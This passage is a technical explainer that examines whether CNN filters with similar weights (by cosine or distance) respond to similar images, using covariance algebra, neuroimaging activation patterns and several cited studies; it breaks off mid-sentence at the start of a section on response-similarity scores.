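# Do convolutional filters with similar weights respond to similar images?

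## The assumption and the two similarities it links

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that takes an image and makes a prediction about it, usually a label such as "dog" or "truck". Most of its layers consist of filters, which are small arrays of numbers called weights. The program slides each filter across the layer's input. Engineers choose the size and number of the filters, and a training algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the predictions on a large set of labelled images are mostly right. These networks became the dominant method for image recognition after 2012, when one had an error rate of 16.4% on the ImageNet benchmark, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up, according to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014).

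We can describe a trained filter by listing its weights or by collecting the images that produce a strong response. People who inspect, compare or shrink convolutional networks often assume that filters with similar weights respond to similar images, and vice versa. Whether that is true depends on what "similar" means for weights and for images, and on where the filters are in the network.

### What a convolutional layer computes

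A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is an array of 32 × 32 × 3 numbers, with one channel each for red, green and blue. In lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, a filter for such an image measures 5 × 5 × 3, which makes 75 weights. At any one position it covers a block of the image of the same shape, the patch. The layer multiplies each number in the patch by the weight that lies over it and adds up the 75 products. That sum is the dot product of filter and patch. Then the layer adds one more learned number, the bias:

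$$z = w \cdot x + b$$

Here $w$ is the filter and $x$ is the patch, both written as lists of 75 numbers, and $b$ is the bias. A 5 × 5 filter fits into a 32 × 32 image at 28 × 28 positions, and the results form a 28 × 28 grid called the feature map. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter and its bias act as one detector applied across the whole image. This detector is called a unit.

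Six filters produce six feature maps, which together form the next layer's 28 × 28 × 6 input. Each filter in that layer must extend through all six channels, so it measures 5 × 5 × 6 in the slides. Each of its six 5 × 5 slices is a kernel, though many authors also use "kernel" for the whole filter. In the network that Zeiler and Fergus trained, a first-layer filter has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights, which apply to colours at particular pixels. A fourth-layer filter has 3 × 3 × 384 = 3,456 weights, which apply to values in the 384 feature maps from the layer below.

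Many networks next apply batch normalisation. During training, the network processes images in batches. For each unit, it computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of $z$ over the batch and all positions, and replaces $z$ with $\gamma (z-\mu)/\sigma + \beta$, where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are two more learned numbers. (After training, it uses fixed averages in place of $\mu$ and $\sigma$.) The network then applies the rectified linear function, ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Some layers end with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window of the feature map.

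A filter from the days before learned ones makes the arithmetic concrete. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) uses the edge filter named after Sobel to illustrate what a useful filter does. In its version for vertical edges it is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -2 & 0 & 2 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

On a patch of uniform grey, the products cancel and the dot product is 0. On a patch with a black left column (0) and a white right column (1), it is 4. Swapping black and white makes it −4, which ReLU turns into 0. With no bias, the unit therefore responds to an edge that goes from dark to light, but not to the same edge reversed.

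The steps after the dot product do not change which patches activate a given unit most strongly, unless batch normalisation's scale $\gamma$ is negative, which reverses the order. The bias shifts all values equally, batch normalisation shifts and rescales them, and ReLU changes only the lowest values. A unit's strongest patches therefore depend only on the direction of $w$, meaning the signs of its weights and the proportions among them. Doubling every weight leaves the list of top patches unchanged.

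### Similar weights, similar images

To compare two filters $u$ and $v$ of the same shape, one writes each as a single long vector. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

where $\|u\|$ is the length of $u$, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). The main alternative is the Euclidean distance $\|u-v\|$, which is 0 for identical filters and has no upper limit. The two can disagree, as variations on the Sobel filter show:

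| The Sobel filter compared with | Cosine | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| itself, all weights doubled | 1 | 3.46 |
| itself, turned by 90 degrees | 0 | 4.90 |
| itself, all signs reversed | −1 | 6.93 |

Doubling a filter's weights doesn't change which patches activate it most strongly. The original and doubled filters have a cosine similarity of 1, but the Euclidean distance between them isn't zero. This is a good reason to prefer cosine for comparing which images activate filters. If both filters have length 1, the choice doesn't matter, because the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos(u,v)$.

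Researchers use both measures. *Incorporating Visual Cortical Lateral Connection Properties into CNN* (2025) takes the Euclidean distance between every pair of kernels and labels it "sim", although a larger value means the kernels are less alike. *WeightNet* (Ma et al., 2020) computed the cosine for all 4,560 pairs among the 96 filters of one layer and found that filters that a second network generates afresh for each image are less alike than ordinary ones.

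To describe a unit by images, one runs a large set of pictures through the network, records how strongly the unit responds at each position, and keeps the pictures, or crops of them, with the highest values. These are the unit's activating images. Zeiler and Fergus showed the top nine for each feature map, cropped to the region that can influence the response. The crops alone do not always make clear what a unit responds to. The nine patches for one unit in the fifth layer appear to have little in common, and Zeiler and Fergus found the common element, grass in the background, only when they traced the activation back to the pixels that had caused it.

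Feature visualization makes images instead of searching for them. An optimiser starts from an arbitrary image and changes its pixels over many small steps to raise the activation. The article *Feature Visualization* distinguishes two targets, a detector at a single position and a whole channel, and mostly uses the channel. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studies the image classifier InceptionV1 one unit at a time, explains why it uses both optimised images and dataset images. An optimised image gives causal evidence, since everything in it is there because it made the unit fire more. Dataset images show how the unit behaves in practice and whether a second, unrelated kind of picture also activates it. Some units, called polysemantic, respond to unrelated kinds of picture. One, labelled 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

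Two collections of images have no inherent measure of similarity. Possible measures range from pixel differences to human judgement. Many researchers avoid choosing among them by using a response correlation, which is the correlation between the two units' activations over the same data.

### Three claims in one

The assumption that the two descriptions agree is really a bundle of claims about the units of a layer:

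1. Units with close filters have similar activating images.
2. Units with similar activating images have close filters.
3. Over all pairs of units in the layer, weight similarity and image similarity put the pairs in the same order.

Different uses rely on different parts of the assumption. Someone who deletes one of two near-duplicate filters to save computation assumes that filters with similar weights respond to similar images. Someone who sees two similar sets of images and concludes that the network has learned the same filter twice assumes the converse, that filters responding to similar images have similar weights. Someone who uses the cosine as a stand-in for response similarity throughout a layer assumes that pairs of filters with a higher cosine also respond more similarly.

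Each claim can hold without the others. In a layer with 4,560 pairs of filters, ten pairs might have cosines above 0.9. All ten may share their activating images, while two hundred other pairs also share theirs despite cosines near zero. This can happen when two input channels always carry the same values, because a filter that reads only one channel and a filter that reads only the other have cosine 0 and can respond identically. In such a layer, filters with similar weights always respond to similar images, but one can infer little about two filters' weights from the similarity of their images. The reverse is also possible. Every pair that responds to similar images may have similar weights, while most pairs with similar weights respond to different images, because the small part in which two filters differ can coincide with the part of the input that varies most. Both implications can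 also hold while the ranking fails, if the ten pairs with the most similar weights are also the ten with the most similar images but the two measures rank the other 4,550 pairs in unrelated orders.

The ranking, for its part, can come out well while the extremes go wrong. The natural way to measure it is a rank correlation, and over 4,560 pairs the coefficient hardly moves if the ten closest pairs of filters respond to different images and ten distant pairs respond to the same ones. (A *perfect* match of the two orders leaves less room. A close pair with different images and a distant pair with similar images would have to swap places between the two lists, so for any fixed cut-offs at least one of the implications must then hold.)

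In *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through Weight Similarity*, Truong and Hasson (2025) arranged 121 units of a small image classifier on an 11 × 11 grid and added a penalty to the training objective. The penalty was the Euclidean distance between the weights of neighbouring units in some networks, and one minus the correlation of their activations in others. The two kinds of network differed in robustness to noise and in how their units responded to orientation, which suggests that the two similarities are not interchangeable. However, the weight penalty brought units with similar activations closer together on the grid than the activation penalty did, which fits the claim that units with similar weights respond similarly. This evidence is indirect for convolutional filters, because the 121 units belong to a fully connected layer, which reads one average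 per feature map instead of patches. Also, similarity forced by a penalty is not the same as similarity that arises in ordinary training.

### Why the first layer makes it look obvious

Most people who have seen convolutional filters have seen those in the first layer, because these can be displayed directly as images. A filter of 7 × 7 × 3 weights has the same format as a tiny colour picture, so one only has to rescale the weights to the range of a screen. Zeiler and Fergus note that visualizing features is common practice but mostly stops at this layer, where the filters still correspond to pixels.

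The pictures are strikingly regular. Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, report that the first layer of every vision model they had looked at consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a striped pattern that fades out towards the edges, the product of a wave and a bell curve:

$$g(x,y) = e^{-(x'^2+y'^2)/2\sigma^2}\cos(\omega x' + \psi)$$

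Here $x'$ and $y'$ are the coordinates after a rotation by the filter's angle, $\omega$ sets the width of the stripes, $\psi$ shifts them, and $\sigma$ sets the overall size. A Gabor function with few stripes is an edge detector. *GaborNet* (2019) gives the 96 first-layer filters of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, as a familiar example of Gabor-like filters. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) matched first-layer filters to Gabor functions and found a mean correlation of 92.61%, but only for the 48 best-fitting filters. The network also had an extra filtering step before that layer, which kept blob-like filters out of it. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision*, edge and blob detectors often emerge whatever task the network trains on.

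Now put the activating images next to the drawings. The teaching site ml4a does this with figures from Zeiler and Fergus. A filter that looks like a diagonal stripe has top patches with strong diagonal slopes, and another filter has dark green squares. Slides from the University of Toronto turn the observation into a rule: a first-layer neuron is most active when its input looks like its weights. The algebra behind the rule is short. The dot product equals

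$$w \cdot x = \|w\|\,\|x\|\cos(w,x)$$

so among patches of equal length $\|x\|$ the largest response goes to the one that points in the same direction as $w$, which is to say the one that looks like the filter, up to contrast. (Real patches differ in length and do not fill all directions evenly. *Convergent Learning* (2015) suggests as much when it traces the higher average activity of some first-layer units to the greater energy of coarse patterns in natural images.)

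The assumption then seems to follow directly. If the patches of unit A look like filter A, the patches of unit B look like filter B, and the two filters look alike, then the two sets of patches must also look alike. By the same reasoning in reverse, similar patches would imply similar filters.

The link between similar weights and similar images can fail even in the first layer. Olah and colleagues note in their overview of InceptionV1 that Gabor filters almost always come in pairs whose weights are negative versions of each other. The cosine similarity within a pair is close to −1, the lowest possible value. Yet both filters respond to edges of the same orientation, with dark and light swapped. Someone sorting patches by eye might well group the two units together, even though their patches are opposites when compared pixel by pixel. Both filters in such a pair excite complex Gabor detectors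 in the second layer, which therefore respond to the edge whichever side is dark.

From the second layer on, filters can no longer be read as pictures, as ml4a points out when discussing the next set of figures from Zeiler and Fergus. The patches that excite a second-layer unit still have plenty in common (concentric rings for one unit, arcs for another), but comparing them with the filter no longer makes sense, because the filter is applied to the first layer's output rather than to pixels. The first layer is therefore no evidence that the assumption holds in deeper layers, though this does not show that the assumption is false there.

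### A training method that uses cosine as tuning

*Convolutional Neural Networks Regularized by Correlated Noise* (Dutta, Tripp and Taylor, 2018) builds the assumption into a method for training networks. Adding random noise to activations during training is a common form of regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training images too closely. This noise is usually independent for each unit. In the visual cortex, however, neurons' random fluctuations tend to be correlated, to a degree that depends on how close the neurons are to each other and how similar their tuning is (which stimuli they prefer). To add this kind of noise to a convolutional layer, Dutta and colleagues needed a numerical measure of how similar any two units are in tuning.

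A neuroscientist would get that number by presenting the same stimuli to both neurons and comparing the responses. Dutta and colleagues flattened the two filters into vectors, took the cosine, and named the result "tuning similarity". The correlation of the noise at two points in the layer is then

$$\rho = \max(a - b\,d,\ 0)\; e^{(k-1)/\tau} + c$$

where $d$ is the scaled distance between their positions in the feature maps, $k$ is the cosine of their filters, and $a$, $b$, $c$ and $\tau$ are constants. For the values that Dutta and colleagues plot ($a = 0.225$, $b = 0.0043$, $c = 0.09$, $\tau = 1.87$), two units at the same position get a noise correlation of about 0.32 if their filters point in the same direction, 0.22 if the filters are perpendicular and 0.17 if they are opposite. The weights change during training, so the correlations change with them.

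The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, plus extra test images in which bars, squares or other shapes hid part of the object. Over ten runs, the plain network classified 75.5% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 80.8% for the network with correlated Gaussian noise and 72.6% and 75.9% for two versions with independent Gaussian noise. When a patch covered the centre of the image, correlated Gaussian noise raised accuracy from 62.1% to 69.1%. Much of the advantage disappeared when the networks also used dropout, an older regulariser that switches off units at random. The plain network and the one with correlated Gaussian noise then both scored 84.2% on ordinary images. Some form of correlated noise gave the highest accuracy in ten of the twelve comparisons on partly hidden images, which covered networks with and without dropout.

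These numbers support using correlated noise as a regulariser, at least in one small network, but they do not test whether the cosine of two filters tracks the tuning of two units. Dutta and colleagues did not report comparing the cosines with response correlations. None of their models keeps the distance term while removing or scrambling the cosine term, so the gain could come from spatial correlation alone. Ranking pairs of filters correctly would also not be enough for the formula, because the size of the cosine sets the strength of the shared noise. Finally, they added the noise only in the first layer, to ten filters that read 3 × 3 patches of colour pixels, where the cosine of two filters is still a comparison of two small pictures.

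## What one linear filter's weights say about the patches that activate it

Dutta and colleagues used the cosine between two units' filters to measure how similarly the units are tuned. When filters act directly on their inputs, each response is a dot product plus a constant. It follows algebraically that whether this measure works depends on how close the filters are and on how the values in the patches vary together.

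### Near-duplicates must respond alike

Take two filters $w_1$ and $w_2$ of the same shape and apply both to the same patch $x$. Leaving out the biases, the two responses differ by

$$|w_1 \cdot x - w_2 \cdot x| = |(w_1 - w_2)\cdot x| \le \|w_1 - w_2\|\,\|x\|$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so if no patch in the data is longer than $R$, the two filters' responses to a patch never differ by more than $R\,\|w_1-w_2\|$. If the filters have different biases, the gap can grow by at most the difference between the biases. ReLU can shrink the gap but not widen it.

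This also limits how much the lists of top patches can differ. If the first unit responds to patch $p$ more strongly than to patch $q$ by a margin of more than $2R\,\|w_1-w_2\|$, then the second unit must also respond more strongly to $p$. The units can therefore rank two patches differently only if the first unit responds to them almost equally. The argument depends on the data only through $R$, so it holds for photographs, noise and the feature maps inside a network.

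So filters that are close enough do have similar activating patches. But "close enough" is a strict condition. For filters of length 1, a cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a distance of 0.14, which allows a gap of $0.14R$ between the responses. Compare that with the size of the responses themselves. If patches of length $R$ pointed evenly in all directions, a filter with $n$ weights and length 1 would have a typical (root-mean-square) response of $R/\sqrt{n}$. With the 147 weights of a first-layer filter in Zeiler and Fergus's network, that is about $0.08R$, which is less than the permitted gap. To push the gap below the typical response, the cosine would have to exceed 0.9966 for those filters, and 0.99986 for the 3,456 weights of a fourth-layer filter. (The strongest responses are larger than the typical one, so the guarantee is somewhat more useful for them.)

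The bound describes the worst case, a patch of full length that points along the difference $w_1 - w_2$. Such patches may be rare or absent in real data. Whether the difference between two filters matters in practice depends on how much the patches vary along $w_1 - w_2$.

### How correlated inputs change the response correlation

The input covariance $S$ records this. It is a square table with one row and one column for each number in the patch. The diagonal entries are the variances of the inputs, and the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the covariance of inputs $i$ and $j$. The response of a filter $w$ then has variance $w^\top S w$, and the correlation between the responses of two filters is

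$$\rho = \frac{w_1^\top S\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top S\, w_1)(w_2^\top S\, w_2)}}$$

Without $S$, this is the formula for the cosine. The two measures agree for every pair of filters only if $S$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, which means that all inputs have the same variance and no two of them correlate. Such inputs are called white noise. The cosine of two filters is therefore the correlation between their responses to white noise.

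When the input is white noise, the correlation between two linear filters' responses equals the cosine of their weight vectors. The two can differ for photographs, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and in deeper layers whole input channels can vary together. *On Correlation of Features Extracted by Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses the cosine as the correlation between features, then groups features by it to estimate how many are redundant.

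Filters with dissimilar weights can respond similarly when the pixels in a patch are correlated. Suppose a patch consists of two neighbouring pixels with a correlation of 0.9. The filter $(1, 0)$ copies the first pixel and the filter $(0, 1)$ copies the second, so their responses also have a correlation of 0.9, although the cosine between the filters is 0. If the two pixels were always equal, the filters $(1, 0)$ and $(-4, 5)$ would respond identically, although their cosine is −0.62.

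Conversely, two filters with similar weights can have negatively correlated responses even when the inputs are uncorrelated, if the inputs' variances differ enough. Suppose two inputs are independent, the first with variance 100 (perhaps the overall brightness of a patch) and the second with variance 1 (perhaps some faint detail). The filters $(0.2, 1)$ and $(-0.2, 1)$ have a cosine of 0.92. Their equal weights on the second input add 1 to the covariance of their responses, but their opposite weights on the first subtract $0.2 \times 0.2 \times 100 = 4$, so the covariance is −3. Each response has variance 5, so the response correlation is −0.6.

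This is consistent with the distance bound. The two filters are 0.4 apart and the patch $(10, 0)$ has length 10, so the bound allows their responses to differ by up to 4. The responses are 2 and −2, so they differ by the full 4, which is almost twice the standard deviation of either response.

Both examples are the most extreme possible for their covariance. Let $\kappa$ be the variance of the inputs along the direction in which they vary most, divided by the variance along the direction in which they vary least. It is 19 in the first example and 100 in the second. Write $\theta$ for the angle between the filters and $\varphi$ for the angle whose cosine is the response correlation. A result from matrix theory, the generalised Wielandt inequality, then gives

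$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}\,\tan\frac{\theta}{2} \;\le\; \tan\frac{\varphi}{2} \;\le\; \sqrt{\kappa}\,\tan\frac{\theta}{2}$$

Two filters are therefore guaranteed a positive response correlation only if their cosine is above $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$. For $\kappa = 100$ the threshold is 0.98, and for $\kappa = 10{,}000$ it is 0.9998. The same fraction is the highest response correlation that two perpendicular filters can have. A particular pair of filters can fall anywhere between these limits, so the inequality gives the range of response correlations possible at a given cosine, but not how often filters in a trained network have a high cosine and a low response correlation.

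These correlations are for the responses before ReLU. If the inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and there is no bias, ReLU changes the correlation from 0.9 to 0.87 in the first example and from −0.6 to −0.35 in the second.

### The average activating patch

The response correlation compares numbers, whereas a person who inspects a unit looks at pictures. For centred Gaussian inputs it is possible to calculate the average of all patches that produce a given response $z$. Split each patch into a part proportional to the response and a remainder:

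$$x = \frac{S w}{w^\top S w}\, z + e$$

The covariance of $x$ with $z$ is $Sw$, and the first part accounts for all of it, so the remainder $e$ does not correlate with $z$. For Gaussian variables, no correlation means independence. The remainder therefore averages to zero at every level of response, and

$$E[x \mid w \cdot x = z] = \frac{z}{w^\top S w}\; S w$$

The average of the patches that activate a filter points along $Sw$, where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the patches, and generally not along $w$. This direction is the same at every positive level of response, so the average of the top hundred patches also has it, apart from sampling error. Each entry of $Sw$ is the covariance of one input with the filter's response. An input with a weight of zero can still be bright in the average patch because it is correlated with inputs that have larger weights.

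In the first example, the filter $(1, 0)$ has an average patch along $(1, 0.9)$, and the filter $(0, 1)$ has an average patch along $(0.9, 1)$. In the second example, the average patch is along $(20, 1)$ for the filter $(0.2, 1)$ and along $(-20, 1)$ for the filter $(-0.2, 1)$.

| Inputs | Filters | Cosine of filters | Response correlation | Cosine of average patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 1 each, correlation 0.9 | $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ | 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
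| Independent, variances 100 and 1 | $(0.2, 1)$ and $(-0.2, 1)$ | 0.92 | −0.6 | −0.995 |

The similarities between two filters' weights, responses and average patches all come from one formula, with $w_1^\top w_2$, $w_1^\top S w_2$ and $w_1^\top S^2 w_2$ as the respective numerators. Each further factor of $S$ gives more influence to the patterns that vary most in the data, so the average patches can look more alike than the responses are. In photographs, coarse patterns of light and dark vary the most, and they can dominate the average patches of two filters that differ mainly in fine detail.

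The individual patches also vary widely around their average. Suppose the patches are white noise with 147 inputs of variance 1, and one patch produces a response four standard deviations above the mean in a filter of length 1. That patch has a length of about 12.7, but its component along the filter has a length of only 4, so the cosine between patch and filter is about 0.31. Such a patch looks mostly like noise, and the filter becomes visible only after averaging many of them.

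### The same distinction in brain research

Researchers who record brain activity with many electrodes often train a linear classifier to distinguish two mental states, then read its weights as a map of the brain regions involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain why this is a mistake. They call $w$ the filter and the vector proportional to $Sw$ the activation pattern.

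Their simplest case has two channels. The first records the signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The filter $(1, -1)$ subtracts the heartbeat and recovers the signal exactly. Its two weights are equal in magnitude, although the second channel contains none of the signal. Multiplying the filter by the covariance of the channels gives a pattern along $(1, 0)$, which correctly shows that only the first channel contains the signal. A weight in a convolutional filter can likewise cancel something that would otherwise disturb the response, and someone who reads the filter as a picture of what the unit detects would misread that weight.

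Haufe and colleagues also ran a simulation with 64 channels and a signal whose true pattern they knew. The signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and noise the remaining 30%. Over 100 data sets, the weights of three kinds of logistic regression had average correlations of 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76 with the true pattern. The patterns computed from the same classifiers reached 0.96 to 0.99. The weights were also large in a corner of the grid where only the distractor was present, and they varied more between data sets than the patterns did.

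According to Haufe and colleagues, one can interpret filter weights directly only if the channels are uncorrelated. That condition is not sufficient, because the inputs with variances 100 and 1 are uncorrelated, yet the filter $(0.2, 1)$ has the pattern $(20, 1)$. For every filter to match its pattern, the variances must also be equal. A single filter can still match its pattern when the inputs are strongly correlated. With the two neighbouring pixels, the filter $(1, 1)$ has the pattern $(1.9, 1.9)$, because $S$ stretches this filter without changing its direction.

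The correction is now routine in brain research. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings and explains that a decoder often gives weight to sources without relevant signal in order to cancel correlated noise.

Neuroscientists cannot read a sensory neuron's weights, so they estimate them from its responses. In spike-triggered averaging, they show random stimuli and average the ones that came just before the neuron fired. According to *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026), this average is parallel to the neuron's filter when the stimuli are Gaussian white noise and the chance of firing depends monotonically on the dot product of stimulus and filter. In the paper's simulation of such a neuron, the average and the true filter had a correlation of 0.990.

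For a second simulated neuron, which responded equally to a stimulus and its negative, the correlation was only 0.061, because opposite stimuli cancel in the average. A first-layer unit with ReLU resembles the first neuron. The complex Gabor detectors in the second layer of InceptionV1, viewed as functions of the pixels, are more like the second, because they respond to an edge whichever side is dark. Neither $w$ nor $Sw$ adequately summarizes the images that activate these detectors.

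When the stimuli are Gaussian but correlated, the spike-triggered average points along $Sw$. *Structured random receptive fields enable informative sensory encodings* describes the standard remedy, which is to multiply the average by the inverse of $S$. *Adaptive Filtering Enhances Information Transmission in Visual Cortex* warns that if some fine patterns hardly vary in the stimuli, the inverse can multiply them by uncontrollably large factors. Even many activating patches reveal little about a filter's weights for patterns that rarely occur in the data, so two filters with nearly the same average patch may differ greatly in those weights.

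Patches of photographs are not Gaussian, so $Sw$ only approximates the average patch that activates the filter. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek, in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, warn that spike-triggered averaging does not recover the correct filter from natural stimuli, even for a neuron whose response depends on a single dot product. They instead search for the direction in the stimuli that carries the most information about the spikes.

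Without the Gaussian assumption, the covariance can be misleading, because two filters with uncorrelated responses can still respond most strongly to the same patches. Suppose a patch has two independent inputs. The first is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the second is 0 in 99% of patches and 10 or −10 with equal probability in the rest. Both inputs have variance 1, so the filters $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ have a cosine of 0 and a response correlation of 0. Yet both filters respond most strongly to the same 0.5% of patches, those whose second input is 10. Since ReLU sets negative values to zero, deeper layers may well receive inputs that are closer to this case than to a Gaussian.

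### Shifted copies of one filter

The comparison so far has applied both filters to the same patch. But a filter's activating images are usually chosen by its strongest response anywhere in the image, so two filters can have the same activating images even if they respond at different positions.

The one-dimensional kernels $(1, -1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, -1)$ both subtract a pixel from its left-hand neighbour, but the second does so one place further to the right. On the row of pixels 9, 9, 2, 2, 2, 2, the first produces the feature map 0, 7, 0, 0 and the second produces 7, 0, 0, 0. Although the cosine of the two kernels is −0.5, one feature map is always a shifted copy of the other except at the edges, so both filters respond most strongly to the same images.

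The response correlation also does not reveal the match, because it is computed with both units at the same position. On white noise it equals the cosine, −0.5. If pixels $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $0.9^k$, it is −0.05, so the units would seem unrelated.

Zhai, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Doubly Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced a measure that takes shifts into account. They noticed that many learned filters look like slightly shifted versions of each other. Their k-translation correlation moves one filter by up to $k$ steps along each spatial dimension, fills the gaps with zeros, and keeps the highest value:

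$$\rho_k(w_i, w_j) = \max_{\substack{-k \le a,\,b \le k \\ (a,b) \neq (0,0)}} \frac{w_i \cdot T_{a,b}(w_j)}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_j\|}$$

Here $T_{a,b}$ shifts a filter by $a$ steps in one dimension and $b$ in the other. Shifting $(0, 1, -1)$ one step to the left turns it into $(1, -1, 0)$, so this pair has a value of 1.

For each convolutional layer of AlexNet and a 19-layer network called VGGNet, Zhai and colleagues averaged each filter's highest 1-translation correlation with any other filter in the layer. For comparison, they filled layers of the same shape with random Gaussian numbers. This baseline is necessary because a maximum over hundreds of filters and several shifts will be above zero even for random weights. In both networks, every layer had a significantly higher average than its random counterpart, and earlier layers generally had higher averages than later ones.

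Zhai and colleagues found that trained filters have closer matches under a one-step shift than random filters do, but the matches need not be shifted copies. A smooth filter changes little when it moves by one step, so two smooth filters that are nearly identical without a shift still match closely after one is shifted. The study compared only weights, so it does not show whether the same images activate the matched units.

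*Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (Thoma, 2017) lists the measure as a general tool for comparing filters, but for that purpose the formula should allow a shift of zero, which it excludes. In one dimension with $k = 1$, it gives two identical copies of $(1, -1, 0)$ a value of −0.5. It also undervalues pairs whose weights run up to the border, because the shift pushes some of those weights out of the frame. Finally, one feature map is an exact shifted copy of the other only if the layer moves its filters one pixel at a time. AlexNet's first layer moves them four pixels at a time, so filters that differ by a shift of one to three pixels sample different places in the image. Even after the best shift, a value below 1 has the same weakness as any other cosine, because the remaining difference may lie along a pattern that varies strongly in the data.

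### An experiment with random kernels

Some training methods push the filters of a layer towards being perpendicular, on the assumption that the feature maps will then overlap less. Belmekki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Map Similarity Reduction in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested the assumption with algebra and a simulation. They measure the similarity of two feature maps $F_1$ and $F_2$ by their inner product, the sum of the products of their values at each position. For an input row $X$ and kernels $K_1$ and $K_2$ with $N$ weights each, they derive

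$$F_1 \cdot F_2 = \sum_{n=-(N-1)}^{N-1} C[n]\,A[n]$$

$$C[n] = \sum_m K_1[m]\,K_2[m+n], \qquad A[n] = \sum_i X[i]\,X[i+n]$$

$C[n]$ is the cross-correlation of the kernels, their inner product after one shifts by $n$ steps. $A[n]$ is the autocorrelation of the input, which compares the row with a copy of itself shifted by $n$ steps. Padding the input with $N-1$ zeros at each end makes the identity exact. It is the single-row version of $w_1^\top S w_2$, without subtracting the mean of the input.

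The term for $n = 0$ is the inner product of the kernels times the squared length of the input. If the kernels are perpendicular, this term is zero but the others remain. For example, the kernels $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$ are perpendicular, but their feature maps are copies of the input shifted one step apart, and the inner product of those maps is $A[1]$. So Belmekki and colleagues are right that perpendicular kernels do not guarantee perpendicular feature maps.

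In the simulation, Belmekki and colleagues generated pairs of kernels with 3, 9 or 16 random weights between −1 and 1, and inputs of 64 random numbers between 0 and 1. An optimiser, either Adam or stochastic gradient descent (SGD), then adjusted the two kernels step by step to bring their inner product towards zero. The researchers recorded how kernel similarity correlated with feature-map similarity, and repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. In a second experiment, the optimiser instead minimised a quantity they call Convolutional Similarity, the sum of $C[n]^2$ over all shifts. The table gives the mean correlation with feature-map similarity in each experiment, with standard deviations in brackets.

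| Kernel length | Optimiser | Correlation, minimising the inner product | Runs in which feature-map similarity fell | Correlation, minimising Convolutional Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Adam | 0.67 (0.28) | 91.8% | 0.80 (0.27) |
| 3 | SGD | 0.35 (0.85) | 67.5% | 0.90 (0.21) |
| 9 | Adam | 0.54 (0.33) | 82.0% | 0.78 (0.27) |
| 9 | SGD | 0.25 (0.87) | 60.7% | 0.85 (0.25) |
| 16 | Adam | 0.47 (0.36) | 77.6% | 0.71 (0.30) |
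| 16 | SGD | 0.54 (0.33) | 71.6% | 0.86 (0.25) |

When the optimiser minimised Convolutional Similarity, the similarity of the feature maps fell in every run.

Belmekki and colleagues found a positive but unreliable relation between kernel similarity and feature-map similarity. All six mean correlations in their first experiment are positive, from 0.25 to 0.67, and making the kernels more nearly perpendicular reduced feature-map similarity in 61% to 92% of runs. But a standard deviation of 0.85 around a mean of 0.35, on a scale from −1 to 1, is possible only if many runs lie near the two ends, where the two similarities either fell together or moved in opposite directions. They write that they have proved "no correlation exists" between perpendicular kernels and less redundant feature maps. Their results contradict that claim, and the identity does not prove it either, since the inner product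 of the kernels is one of its terms.

Much of the unreliability comes from the choice of inputs. Numbers drawn between 0 and 1 average 0.5, so a row has a large inner product with a shifted copy of itself even though its values are independent. For a long row, $A[1]$ is about three quarters of $A[0]$. The terms with $n \neq 0$ mostly reflect the mean of the input, so two kernels whose weights have large sums produce similar feature maps whatever their shapes. Across random pairs of kernels and long inputs of this kind, the identity implies that the correlation between the two inner products is about 0.69 for three weights, 0.43 for nine and 0.33 for sixteen. The correlation would approach 1 if the input values were independent and centred on zero.

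ReLU produces inputs that are never negative in real networks, but a response correlation subtracts the mean first. Away from the padded ends, the inputs in this simulation have equal variances and no correlations, so the response correlation of two kernels would be exactly their cosine. The simulation therefore shows the effect of an uncentred input, but not the effect of correlations between neighbouring pixels, which these synthetic rows lack.

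The higher correlations for Convolutional Similarity also call for some caution. Cross-correlating two kernels is like multiplying two polynomials, and the product of two polynomials is zero only if one of them is zero. The sum of $C[n]^2$ can therefore approach zero only if one of the kernels shrinks towards zero, which the objective does not prevent. That kernel's feature map then shrinks too, which is enough to reduce its inner product with any other feature map. An experiment with kernels of fixed norm would separate this effect from a real change in what the two kernels detect.

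## How the similarity of activating images is measured

The inner product that Belmekki and colleagues used depends on how strongly each unit responds overall. Most other scores for the similarity of two units do not, but they have other problems. Depending on the score, the same pair of filters can support or contradict the assumption that filters with similar weights respond to similar images.

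### Scores that compare responses

If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations of two units at every position of every image in a dataset, their response correlation is

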